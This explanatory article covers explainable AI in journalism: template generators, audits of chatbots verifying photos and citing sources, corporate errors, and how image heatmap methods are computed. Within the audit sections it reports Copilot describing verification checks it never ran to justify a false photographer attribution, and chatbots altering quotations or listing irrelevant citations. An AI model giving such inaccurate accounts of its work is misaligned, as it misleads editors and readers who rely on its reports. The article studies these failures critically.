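# Explaining what text generators and image recognisers do: methods, evidence and public trust

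## What opacity means in text generators and image recognisers

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to make the results of computer models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by them. A text generator is any program that produces written language, from a fill-in template to the large language model behind a chatbot. An image recogniser is a program that identifies what a picture shows, either by choosing from a fixed list of labels or by answering in words. Both kinds of program can be opaque, meaning that the people affected by their output cannot find out why they produced it.

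### Programs that follow written rules

The simplest text generators fill gaps in sentences that people wrote beforehand. Journalists at RADAR, a British news agency, write fragments of text and attach if-then-else rules to them, as Nieman Lab described. An earthquake report might get one adjective for a weak quake and another for a strong one.

The Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, began automating its stories on company earnings in 2014 with a program called Wordsmith. According to Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom*, AP editors had to decide in advance which storylines the figures could support: a profit or a loss, a result above or below what analysts expected, a better or worse quarter than the last. A reporter has a rough sense of when a company has missed expectations badly, but the editors had to give Wordsmith exact ranges, which determine both the wording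 and whether the miss goes in the headline. Wordsmith draws its phrases from a stock that follows the AP stylebook.

Because people set the rules, they can find the source of a mistake. In July 2015 Wordsmith generated a report that Netflix's share price had fallen 71 percent, when it had more than doubled since January. Netflix had split each share into seven, the data feed did not reflect the split, and Wordsmith had no check for implausible figures.

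A sports system failed more visibly in August 2023, when the *Columbus Dispatch*, an Ohio newspaper, published a soccer report with two placeholders in capital letters where the teams' mascots belonged. Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) reproduced the sentence. Jay Allred, co-founder of Lede AI, which supplied the software, blamed bugs in custom code in an interview for On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. Readers had also mocked the phrase "close encounters of the athletic kind", which Allred said a person had written and the company had since removed. The interviewer had found that phrase or similar ones in more than 140 articles on Allred's own news site, so even a fault with an identifiable cause can appear in many articles before anyone finds that cause.

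Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, measured how quickly a person can trace a word in the output to the line of code that produced it. They had several language models write a Python program that turns database facts into sentences, so that (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810) become "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." The finished program runs without any language model, and programs of this type average 168 lines. Two software engineers studied the code, then looked at 25 outputs with one random word highlighted and named the line responsible for each word. An answer counted as correct if deleting that line made the word disappear. All the answers were correct, and they took 9.6 seconds on average. The sample is tiny, and both engineers write Python for a living, so an editor might do much worse.

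### Programs that learn

A large language model's output depends on billions of internal numbers, called weights, rather than on a written rule that someone could delete. Its builders train it on large amounts of text, adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. To write, the model converts the text so far into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. After "The council voted on Tuesday to", the most likely options might be "approve" at 0.41, "reject" at 0.12 and "delay" at 0.06. The program picks one option, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

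An editor who wonders why a text generator used "approve" in a story about a council can obtain the probability the model gave that word, 0.41. That figure does not show that the council approved anything, and the reason for it is spread across the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model performs billions of computations for each word, and the strategies encoded in them "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

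Image recognisers can also be transparent or opaque. Suppose a packing plant uses a hand-written rule that labels a tomato "ripe" if more than 60 percent of its pixels are redder than a set shade. If the machine rejects a good tomato, the operator can look up the count, find 52 percent, and change the lighting or the threshold. A neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations, also starts from pixels. It takes the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture and combines them with its learned weights to produce a score for each label. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, illustrated the result with the output "This is a cat (p = 0.93)". They contrasted it with an output users would prefer, which gives the same label along with the grounds for it, such as fur, whiskers and claws.

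Engineers put up with opacity because learned models can do far more than written rules. Gunning and Aha drew a graph of this as a trade-off, with the most accurate methods the least explainable, though they called the graph "notional" and plotted no measurements. In narrow tasks the trade-off can disappear. Lango and Dušek had six specialists check 100 outputs from each of three systems. They found unsupported facts in 40 outputs from BART, an older neural model, in 5 from the language model Llama 3.3, and in none from a rule-based program. But the program handles only the types of fact it was written to handle, and unfamiliar date formats made some versions crash.

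### Secrecy, lack of training, and scale

Different things can stop people from finding out why a system produced something, and one is secrecy. Readers of the *Dispatch* could not see Lede AI's templates, although any of them could have understood one. Only the owner, or someone with power over the owner, can end this kind of opacity. A Tow Center report on algorithmic accountability listed what an owner might publish or show in confidence to an outside auditor, including error rates, the training data and its possible bias, and the thresholds used to classify cases.

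Lack of training is a separate obstacle. Lango and Dušek put their programs in a public repository, but people who cannot read Python still cannot understand the code. Professionals face this difficulty too. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) described engineers who give managers a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have provided a transparent account. The managers instead want to know whether the data are reliable in all conditions and how the prediction would change if they took some feasible step.

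Large neural networks remain opaque even when experts have full access to them, because the computation is too large for even their developers to follow. Anyone can download the 70 billion weights of Llama 3.3, but no expert can tell from them why the model wrote a particular sentence. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which Computer Weekly quoted, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

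Explanation methods are designed to address the opacity that comes from scale. They reduce billions of computations to something short enough to inspect, such as a list of the words that most affected the output. They help readers without technical training only if someone also explains the result in terms those readers already know. They do little about secrecy, because many of them need access to the model's weights, which the owner can withhold. Some methods work without the weights by changing the input and observing the output.

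### When a convincing explanation is wrong

A short explanation of a long computation can be wrong without its wording revealing the mistake. Researchers therefore distinguish between whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it is correct about what made the model give its output, and whether it is plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader.

A newspaper archive might use an image recogniser that labels a photograph "flood" and gives the explanation "Water covers the street and the cars are half submerged." The picture editor sees the water and the cars and accepts the explanation. But most of the flood pictures in the training data also showed rescue workers in orange jackets, and the network has learned to respond to the orange. The label stays the same if a technician paints out the water, but changes to "street scene" if the technician turns the jackets grey. The explanation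 describes the photograph accurately but not how the model chose the label. A faithful explanation would have pointed to the jackets. The editor might well have found it absurd, but it would have shown that the recogniser could mistake roadworks for a flood.

The editor could not have caught the error by reading more carefully, because it was discovered only when someone altered the picture and ran the model again. For the same reason, a high approval rating from users is evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

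### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations of neural networks are "post hoc", meaning that researchers compute them for a finished model that nobody built to be understood. Examples include heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed to a label, and simplified stand-in models that researchers fit to a network's inputs and outputs. Producing such an explanation does not establish that it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the network reached its output. The reasoning that a language model writes before its answer may also be unfaithful, because that text is itself generated output.

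The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read the steps that lead to its decision. Template systems and the programs of Lango and Dušek qualify. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (Warczyński, Lango and Dušek, 2025) describes a similar program obtained from a language model. An image recogniser can be partly interpretable. For example, it might score "standing water" and "submerged vehicle" separately, then add the scores using a visible formula to decide whether to label the image "flood". A person can inspect the formula but not the network that produces the scores, and the "standing water" score could still depend on orange jackets.

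An explanation may cover one decision, such as why a photograph was labelled "flood", or the whole model, including what it generally responds to and where it tends to fail. Explaining the "flood" label does not show how the recogniser treats pictures taken at night. Paterakis and colleagues noted that researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently.

### What developers, editors and readers need

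A developer wants detail that helps to repair the system, and can use a chart of internal activity that would mean nothing to anyone else. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from the American defence research agency DARPA, distinguishes explanations by audience. Those for developers expose the system's finer workings so that the developers can modify them, those for end users support a decision, and those for regulators help to establish that a pattern of decisions is defensible.

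Editors are closer to Turek's end users, but they must also answer for what they publish. Before publication, they have to decide whether a passage or caption is safe to run. After an error, they need to know what caused it and whether it will happen again. Template systems serve that need well. When ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, commissioned automated profiles of 52,000 schools, most of the early drafts contained errors, according to Nieman Reports. Editors marked them up, and developers changed the code so that the errors would not recur. A large language model has no such rule to correct, so an editor can reword the instructions but can't be sure that will fix the error.

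A reader has less information and usually less time. Diakopoulos observed in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making* that readers sometimes have difficulty telling automated articles from human ones. In 2015, many users of a *New York Times* feature on the best and worst places to grow up did not notice that software had assembled the text to suit their location. Such a reader can use only modest information about a claim: where it came from, how far to rely on it, and who will correct it. Allred's news site signs its automated sports briefs "Otto Newsdesk" and identifies that author as an AI tool. This is a disclosure label, a notice that AI had a part in making the content. It shows the reader how the brief was produced but doesn't explain why the brief calls a game a blowout.

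### How the field arose

Early artificial intelligence had less need for a science of explanation because programs in the 1970s reasoned with hand-written rules. MYCIN, a research system for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Gunning and Aha judged that such traces did not meet users' needs, since a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. The systems were also too brittle for real-world use. Neural networks and other learned models worked better but did not produce traces that people could read.

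DARPA launched its explainable AI programme in May 2017. It defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Eleven teams built models and ways of presenting explanations, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The programme was meant to help people such as intelligence analysts, who must decide whether to act on a recommendation. Gunning and Aha therefore insisted on judging explanations by how much they help people. By Turek's count, the programme's studies had involved about 12,700 participants by the time it ended in 2021. Its managers concluded that no single solution existed, because different users need different explanations.

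In journalism, interest in opacity grew out of professional ethics. For *Algorithmic Transparency in the News Media*, Diakopoulos and Koliska (2017) held focus groups with 50 people from the news media and universities and asked what a newsroom could disclose about its algorithms. They sorted the answers into four layers: the data, the model, the inferences it draws, and the interface the audience sees. Participants also pointed to obstacles, chiefly that news organisations had little incentive to disclose and that readers might be overwhelmed by the information. It is doubtful that the pair coined the term "algorithmic transparency", as some accounts say, because it also occurs in the Tow Center report. Diakopoulos wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that transparency is "not a silver bullet". Disclosure of this kind addresses opacity caused by secrecy, whereas DARPA's researchers were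 working on opacity caused by scale. A newsroom that uses a large language model from an outside company faces both.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these problems in several ways, and the methods differ in what they can establish.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of deployed systems | Put questions or pictures to a system in public use and count its errors | Usually, why the errors occur |
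| Mathematical results | Prove what an explanation method can or cannot do under stated assumptions | Whether a real model meets the assumptions |
| Experiments on models | Change the input or the model's internals and check whether the explanation still fits | Whether a person would understand the explanation |
| Experiments with people | Show people explanations, then have them predict the model's output or spot its mistakes | Whether the result holds for other tasks and other users |
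| Surveys | Ask people what they trust and what they want to know | What the same people do when they meet a real article |
| Studies of newsrooms and law | Interview editors and read policies and statutes, including any legal right to an explanation | Whether the rules leave anyone better informed |

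## What audits of deployed systems show about opacity and editorial trust

Auditors can test a deployed system without the owner's permission or the model's weights, so journalists have run many of these tests themselves. The results help a newsroom decide how much to rely on an answer when nobody can find out how the program reached it.

### Why an editor needs reasons and sources

Editors must check claims, correct them and answer for them, and each of these duties requires a source or a reason. Suppose a text generator drafts a story in which a council approves a housing plan by seven votes to two. To check the figure, the editor needs a source such as the minutes. A reporter who wrote the story could hand over a notebook. The program can supply a link, but the editor must open it to see whether it leads to the minutes and whether they contain that figure.

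If the vote was really six to three, the minutes are enough for a correction, but preventing the next error requires knowing what caused this one. The program may have found the minutes of a different meeting, misread the right ones, or produced a plausible figure without using any document. A better search tool would help in the first case but not in the last. Because the system is opaque, the editor has to guess which happened.

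*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, describes editorial authority as a combination of decision rights (who chooses what gets published), grounds for belief (whose claims count as knowledge) and responsibility (who answers for the outcome). It argues that when a language model picks a story's angle or sources, the model makes some of the editorial decisions but the journalist remains accountable. If the story turns out to be slanted, the developer, the newsroom that set up the tool and the editor who approved the text have all contributed, and no one can say whose choice caused the slant. The review calls this a "responsibility gap".

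An explanation can widen that gap. Sorrentino and colleagues give the example of a generated note saying that a framing "serves the public interest". The editor can cite the note as evidence of diligence, although it does not record how the model chose the framing. Their review interprets about 200 earlier works and takes no measurements of its own, so it gives reason to expect this problem but does not estimate how common it is.

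Editors cannot look inside a reporter's head, so newsrooms ask for evidence that anyone can examine, such as a document, a recording or a second witness. The same approach could work for a text generator whose weights nobody can interpret, provided its links reliably led to passages that supported its claims. Editors could then check the claims and handle much of the correction, although the system would remain opaque. Auditors can count how often the links support the claims and how often the system's stated reasons are accurate.

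### Ten press photographs

In the summer of 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how well chatbots verify photographs, a basic job of a picture desk. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports the results. The researchers gave ten pictures by agency photojournalists, all of news events that tend to attract misinformation, to two versions of ChatGPT and to Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They asked whether each picture was real, who took it, and where and when. A fact-checker could find all this fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which matches a picture's colours, shapes and textures against a database.

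The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right place, date and photographer. Of 280 answers, 14 (5 percent) met that standard. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, succeeded just over a quarter of the time. If each chatbot answered an equal share of the queries, GPT-5 produced about 11 of the 14 correct answers. It also seemed to work differently from the others, because it sometimes returned links to pages containing the same picture, as a reverse image search would.

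The other models generally described the picture in words and searched for that description. This method loses much of the visual detail, so one description can fit many photographs. An older ChatGPT model, o4-mini-high, misidentified a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco as one in a Ukrainian city under shelling. Both scenes fit the description of a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

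Perplexity got only one of the ten photographs right, a picture of people walking through flooded streets in Valencia that Alberto Saiz took for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024. Its written steps began with a car's number plate, where black characters on white and part of a blue European Union band suggested Spain. The stucco walls with stone or brick trim fitted southern Europe, and the muddy brown water fitted the Valencia disaster. Perplexity then searched for the event and its date, looked for photographers who had covered it, and identified Saiz.

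Grok, running in its "Deep Research" mode, picked out many of the same clues, along with a shirt with the words "Venice Beach", and narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. It settled on floods in Venice because the other clues suggested Europe. CJR found that a wrong location often led to a wrong date and photographer.

Grok's written reasoning would have been useful to a picture editor. The editor could reject the shirt as evidence, because people wear shirts from places they have never lived in, and keep the number plate. Each clue is visible in the photograph, so the editor could check it without knowing how the model works. An audit can't settle whether such written steps accurately describe the computation that produced the answer.

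Every model also labelled at least one of these genuine photographs as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high mislabelled six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that a thorough search had not found it in reputable outlets. An editor could have disproved that claim with one search. Sometimes a chatbot labelled a downloaded photograph as AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph as real, or the reverse.

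Copilot produced the most misleading explanation in the test. Given a screenshot of a photograph from the Myanmar earthquake, it listed checks that it had not run as the basis for its conclusion: a review of camera metadata, reverse searches on three services, a shadow analysis using a tool from the investigative group Bellingcat, and a search of American copyright records. The screenshot had no camera metadata to extract. Copilot concluded that one John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. An editor who believed the list would have had no reason to run the searches that could show it was false. Asking for the search results, with links, would have been a better safeguard than asking for an account of the method.

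The Tow Center could not measure how often chatbots accept fakes because all ten photographs were real. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), reporting for the news agency AFP in *AI's blind spot*, found instances of that error. Google's AI search mode classified as authentic a fabricated picture that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. AFP traced the picture to a web developer who had made it with Google's own image generator. In another case, Gemini and Copilot both classified as authentic a picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir that someone had made with Gemini.

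These are individual failures, so they cannot be used to estimate an error rate. Two outside specialists blamed the way developers train such models, but Google did not respond to AFP's questions, so the cause is unconfirmed. AFP's fact-checkers debunked the picture of Co without knowing the cause, because they found the man who had made it.

### Citations that do not support the answer

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by CJR in March 2025, Tow Center researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each. They gave all 200 excerpts to eight AI search tools, 1,600 queries in total, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts that returned the original article in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

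The tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37 percent, and Grok 3 the highest, 94 percent. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses, and it never declined to answer. The paid chatbots Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more correct answers than their free counterparts, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

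The task was unusual, since few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. CJR also noted that the researchers ran each query only once, and that a second run would probably produce different answers. But the test is still relevant to editors, because a program that cannot identify the source of a passage it is given is unlikely to provide reliable sources for its own sentences.

Another 2025 audit used real audience questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. In May and June, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing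 which assistant had produced them, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, compared with 20 percent for accuracy. Gemini raised the sourcing figure considerably, because 72 percent of its answers had significant sourcing problems, against 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to any specific article in 42 percent of its answers.

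Some of the faults would be hard for an editor to notice. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed a claim about climate change to "CBC News reports", but the link led to the American broadcaster NPR, and none of the five sources listed was from CBC. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's statement that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" to say that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The meaning is close enough to pass a quick reading, but a newspaper that printed the altered quotation would be attributing words to her that she did not say. The EBU study reported significant problems with quotations in 12 percent of the answers that contained any.

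More links did not necessarily mean better support. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but used only three. The other six included an article on a mumps outbreak and another on first-class train seats. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

The broadcasters are not neutral judges, because they compete with these assistants for readers, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevented graders from favouring one product over another, but it could not remove a shared dislike of all four. Asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material may also have produced errors that ordinary users would not see. Even so, whether a quotation is invented or a link is dead does not depend on the grader's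 opinion of the assistants.

### How newer models do

Developers have since replaced many of the models in those tests, so the 2025 scores are best read as a record of past performance. Results were already improving in the BBC's own tests, where its journalists found significant problems in 51 percent of answers in December 2024 and 37 percent six months later. The two rounds used different versions of the products and only a few hundred answers each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

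Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots of a later generation over two weeks in February 2026. Each day they generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages, 2,100 in all, and put them to the chatbots with web search switched on. They also recorded how often answers included at least one link.

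| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers with a link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

These scores are far better than any in the earlier audits, but the test was easier in one respect, because each question came with five possible answers. When the researchers removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy fell from about 87 percent to about 70 percent. When they added a small false detail to a question, as a reader with a hazy memory might, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 percent, and the weakest model answered as if the false detail were true 64 percent of the time.

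The right-hand column may be more useful to an editor. GPT-5 supplied a link almost every time and was wrong on about one question in seven, while Gemini 3 Pro linked less often and was right more often. Suzgun and colleagues compared only six chatbots and found no statistically significant relation between how often a chatbot linked and how often it was right. A link is therefore a poor sign that an answer is correct, and an editor still has to follow it.

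Other results from 2026 depend heavily on the questions asked. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and found a factual error in nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections (as reported in Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). Chatbots did better in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The testers put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

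Chatbots can still get breaking news badly wrong. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) recalled a test that Wired ran after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Some chatbots gave wildly inaccurate answers, including one that began "That didn't happen".

The newer evidence on pictures consists mostly of single cases. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Grok repeatedly identified an altered photograph of a White House dinner for Xi Jinping as authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Copilot cited insufficient evidence. An editor who consulted only one of these chatbots would not have known that others disagreed. A month earlier, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) had found that several models gave misinformation about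 fake content circulating online, even after the charity had published articles about it.

### Looking for causes from the outside

For a given set of questions at a given time, an audit can measure how often a product's answers are wrong and how often the cited sources fail to support them, but it cannot by itself show why. The EBU suggested that Gemini might have made false references to broadcasters because it was asked to use their material, though it said it could not be sure.

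The Tow Center met the same limit with *National Geographic*, which had barred Perplexity's web crawler, the program that collects pages for it. Perplexity's free version still identified all ten excerpts from the magazine's paywalled articles. It may have crawled the site anyway or found the text quoted elsewhere, and the answers would be the same in either case. The obstacle here is secrecy, since the company's records could presumably settle the question.

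Auditors can learn more about why a system behaves as it does by changing one part of a prompt and comparing the answers. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked four chatbots about 140 Canadian news articles with web search switched on. By default, 52 percent of the answers linked to a Canadian site, but only 28 percent named a Canadian source in the text. When the prompt asked for sources, the naming rate rose to between 74 percent for Grok and 97 percent for Claude. The chatbots could evidently name their sources, so the omission reflects how their developers set them up. Developers could fix this without making the models any less opaque.

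When Suzgun and colleagues also switched off web search, accuracy fell to between 51 and 61 percent. Of the 1,497 errors they classified, they attributed 71.5 percent to the search stage, where the chatbot found nothing useful or found the wrong source. For a Hindi question about Indian sailors' share of the world's merchant seafarers, the chatbots relied on English-language sources, which gave 10 to 12 percent, while the BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent. An editor who followed the link would have found the chatbot's figure there and might have stopped checking.

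This is about as close as an audit has come to explaining why a system makes errors, and it gives newsrooms a useful reason to check the choice of source before worrying about the model's reasoning. But three language models sorted the errors by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 54.5 percent of them. The category "wrong source" also doesn't explain why the search ranked that source first.

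### When the owner could not give a reason

Companies can examine their own systems far more closely than any auditor can, yet some have responded to serious errors without publicly explaining the cause. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos had labelled photos of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the label. *Wired* found in 2018 that searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" still returned nothing, and the *New York Times* found the block still in place in 2023. Former employees told the newspaper that the training photos had included too few Black people.

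An explanation of the single decision would probably not have prevented the harm. A heatmap might have shown that the network responded to the faces, but that would have been unsurprising and would have come after Alciné had been insulted. Ordinary testing before release, with error rates counted separately for people with darker skin, would have been much more likely to expose the fault. Knowing the cause matters more for the repair. Blocking the label did not require engineers to understand why the network confused the two. If they could have shown the cause, and that new training pictures had fixed the confusion, they might have been able to restore the label.

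In late 2024 Apple introduced a feature that used a text generator to condense several phone notifications into one line. In November it reduced a *New York Times* alert about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". In December it summarised BBC alerts, under the BBC's name, as "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had not shot himself. After complaints, Apple first promised to mark the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news apps in January 2025.

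Anyone who compared "Netanyahu arrested" with the original alert would have seen the mistake without knowing anything about the model, but nobody did so before the summary reached people's phones. The BBC's editors could not approve or withdraw the line, although it carried the BBC's name. In the terms used by Sorrentino and colleagues, Apple held the decision rights, while readers could reasonably hold the BBC responsible. Attaching an explanation to each summary would not have changed that. Apple could have prevented the error by checking summaries against the alerts or by letting publishers opt out.

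An explanation might have helped more in a case from October 2026. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector for AI images had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google later updated the tool. That label covers everything from a wholly invented scene to a retouched sky, and a picture desk would treat those very differently. The desk could have established whether the scene was real by asking the photographer for the original file, as it usually does. If the detector had also marked the part of the picture that triggered the label, the desk would have known where to compare the picture with the original.

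## How image heatmaps are computed and what has been proved about them

The colours in a heatmap show attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the picture contributed to the label. Researchers commonly calculate these scores in five ways: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and Shapley values. These methods measure different things, so they can produce different heatmaps for the same photograph and image recogniser.

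Suppose a recogniser's "flood" score depends on two parts of a photograph, water in the street and a row of half-submerged cars. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for how visible the water and the cars are, from 0 (painted over) to 1 (fully visible), and let the score be

F = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The score F is the sum of x₁ and x₂, capped at 1. In the original photograph, x₁, x₂ and F all equal 1. Either part alone would give the full score.

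### The plain gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. The slope for the i-th number, xᵢ, is written ∂F/∂xᵢ and is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays the same. For a colour picture, researchers usually take the steepest of a pixel's three slopes (red, green and blue), ignore its sign and draw it as brightness. The calculation is quick but requires the network's weights. The heatmap shows which pixels would change the score fastest if someone altered them slightly.

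In the flood photograph, x₁ + x₂ is 2, well above the cap. Dimming the water to 0.9 lowers the sum to 1.9 and leaves the score at 1. Both slopes are therefore zero, and the heatmap is blank. Painting out either part alone also leaves the score at 1, because the other part is enough to reach the cap. An editor who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, but painting out both reduces the score to 0.

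### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with such flat regions. The user chooses a baseline picture x′, often a completely black one. The software blends the baseline into the photograph in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the results, and multiplies each average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline:

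IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is how far the blend has moved from the baseline (α = 0) to the photograph (α = 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the blend at α is (α, α) and its score is min(1, 2α). The score's slope with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by each input's change, 1 − 0, gives 0.5 each for the water and the cars, which add up to the whole rise in the score from 0 to 1.

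Integrated gradients divide up the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. The method needs the gradient at many blends of the two images, typically 20 to 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues. When they applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the heatmap concentrated on a few lesions, with positive scores around the lesions' edges and negative scores inside them. That pattern makes the heatmap plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful to how the network computes its grade.

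### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses an inner layer of a convolutional network, a common type of image recogniser. Such a layer contains many feature maps, small grids that record where in the picture the network has detected some learned pattern. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

wₖ = average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over the grid

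heatmap = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Aₖ is the k-th feature map, and y is the label's score before the network converts it into a probability. Suppose a layer has two feature maps, each a two-by-two grid. The first has a weight of 0.5 and values of 3 at the bottom left and 1 at the bottom right. The second has a weight of −0.4 and values of 2 at the top left and 1 at the bottom right. The weighted sums are 1.5 at the bottom left, 0.1 at the bottom right and −0.8 at the top left. Grad-CAM changes the −0.8 to zero, so the heatmap highlights the bottom left but does not show that something at the top left counted against the label.

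The software then enlarges the grid to fit the photograph. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last grid has seven cells on each side, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a standard input. A heatmap that coarse can locate a row of cars but not a number plate. Grad-CAM shows roughly where the network found patterns that favour the label. It needs access to the network's internal activity as well as its gradients. Because it uses the gradient only at the photograph itself, it also produces a blank heatmap if the score is flat there.

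### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does not need the weights. It divides the photograph into patches, paints over random selections of them, and records the recogniser's score for each altered picture. It then fits a simple linear formula to those scores, choosing the coefficients b that minimise

Σ w(z) × (F(z) − b₀ − b₁z₁ − … − bₙzₙ)²

In this formula, zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and w(z) gives more weight to pictures that resemble the original. The coefficient bᵢ sets the colour of patch i. The heatmap therefore shows which patches matter in a simplified stand-in for the recogniser.

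Two patches, each shown or hidden, give four possible pictures. The score is 0 when both patches are hidden and 1 otherwise. If all four pictures count equally, the best fit is 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂. The attributions are again 0.5 each, but the formula is off by 0.25 for every picture, including the original, for which it predicts 1.25 instead of 1. A user can measure this error and should distrust the heatmap if the error is large. The result also depends on how much LIME alters the picture. If it only dimmed the patches by up to 10 percent, every score would be 1 and both coefficients would be zero.

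### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing winnings among players. The software reveals the parts of a picture one at a time, records how much each adds to the score, and averages over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ (s! (n − s − 1)! / n!) × (v(S with j) − v(S))

The sum covers every set S of parts that leaves out part j. Here s is the number of parts in S, n is the number of parts in the picture, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are visible. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before j.

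In the flood photograph, whichever of the water and the cars is revealed first adds 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each averages 0.5 over the two orders, the same as for integrated gradients.

SHAP needs only the model's scores, but calculating it exactly requires a score for every subset of patches, which means 1,024 scores for ten patches and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. In practice, software therefore groups pixels and samples the subsets. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) describes the shortcut that Lundberg and Lee used. Shapley values are also the solution to a fitting problem like LIME's, with weights that favour pictures in which nearly everything is hidden or nearly everything is visible.

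### How the baseline changes the heatmap

Now suppose the cars count only if there is also water, and the score is

G = x₁ + x₁x₂
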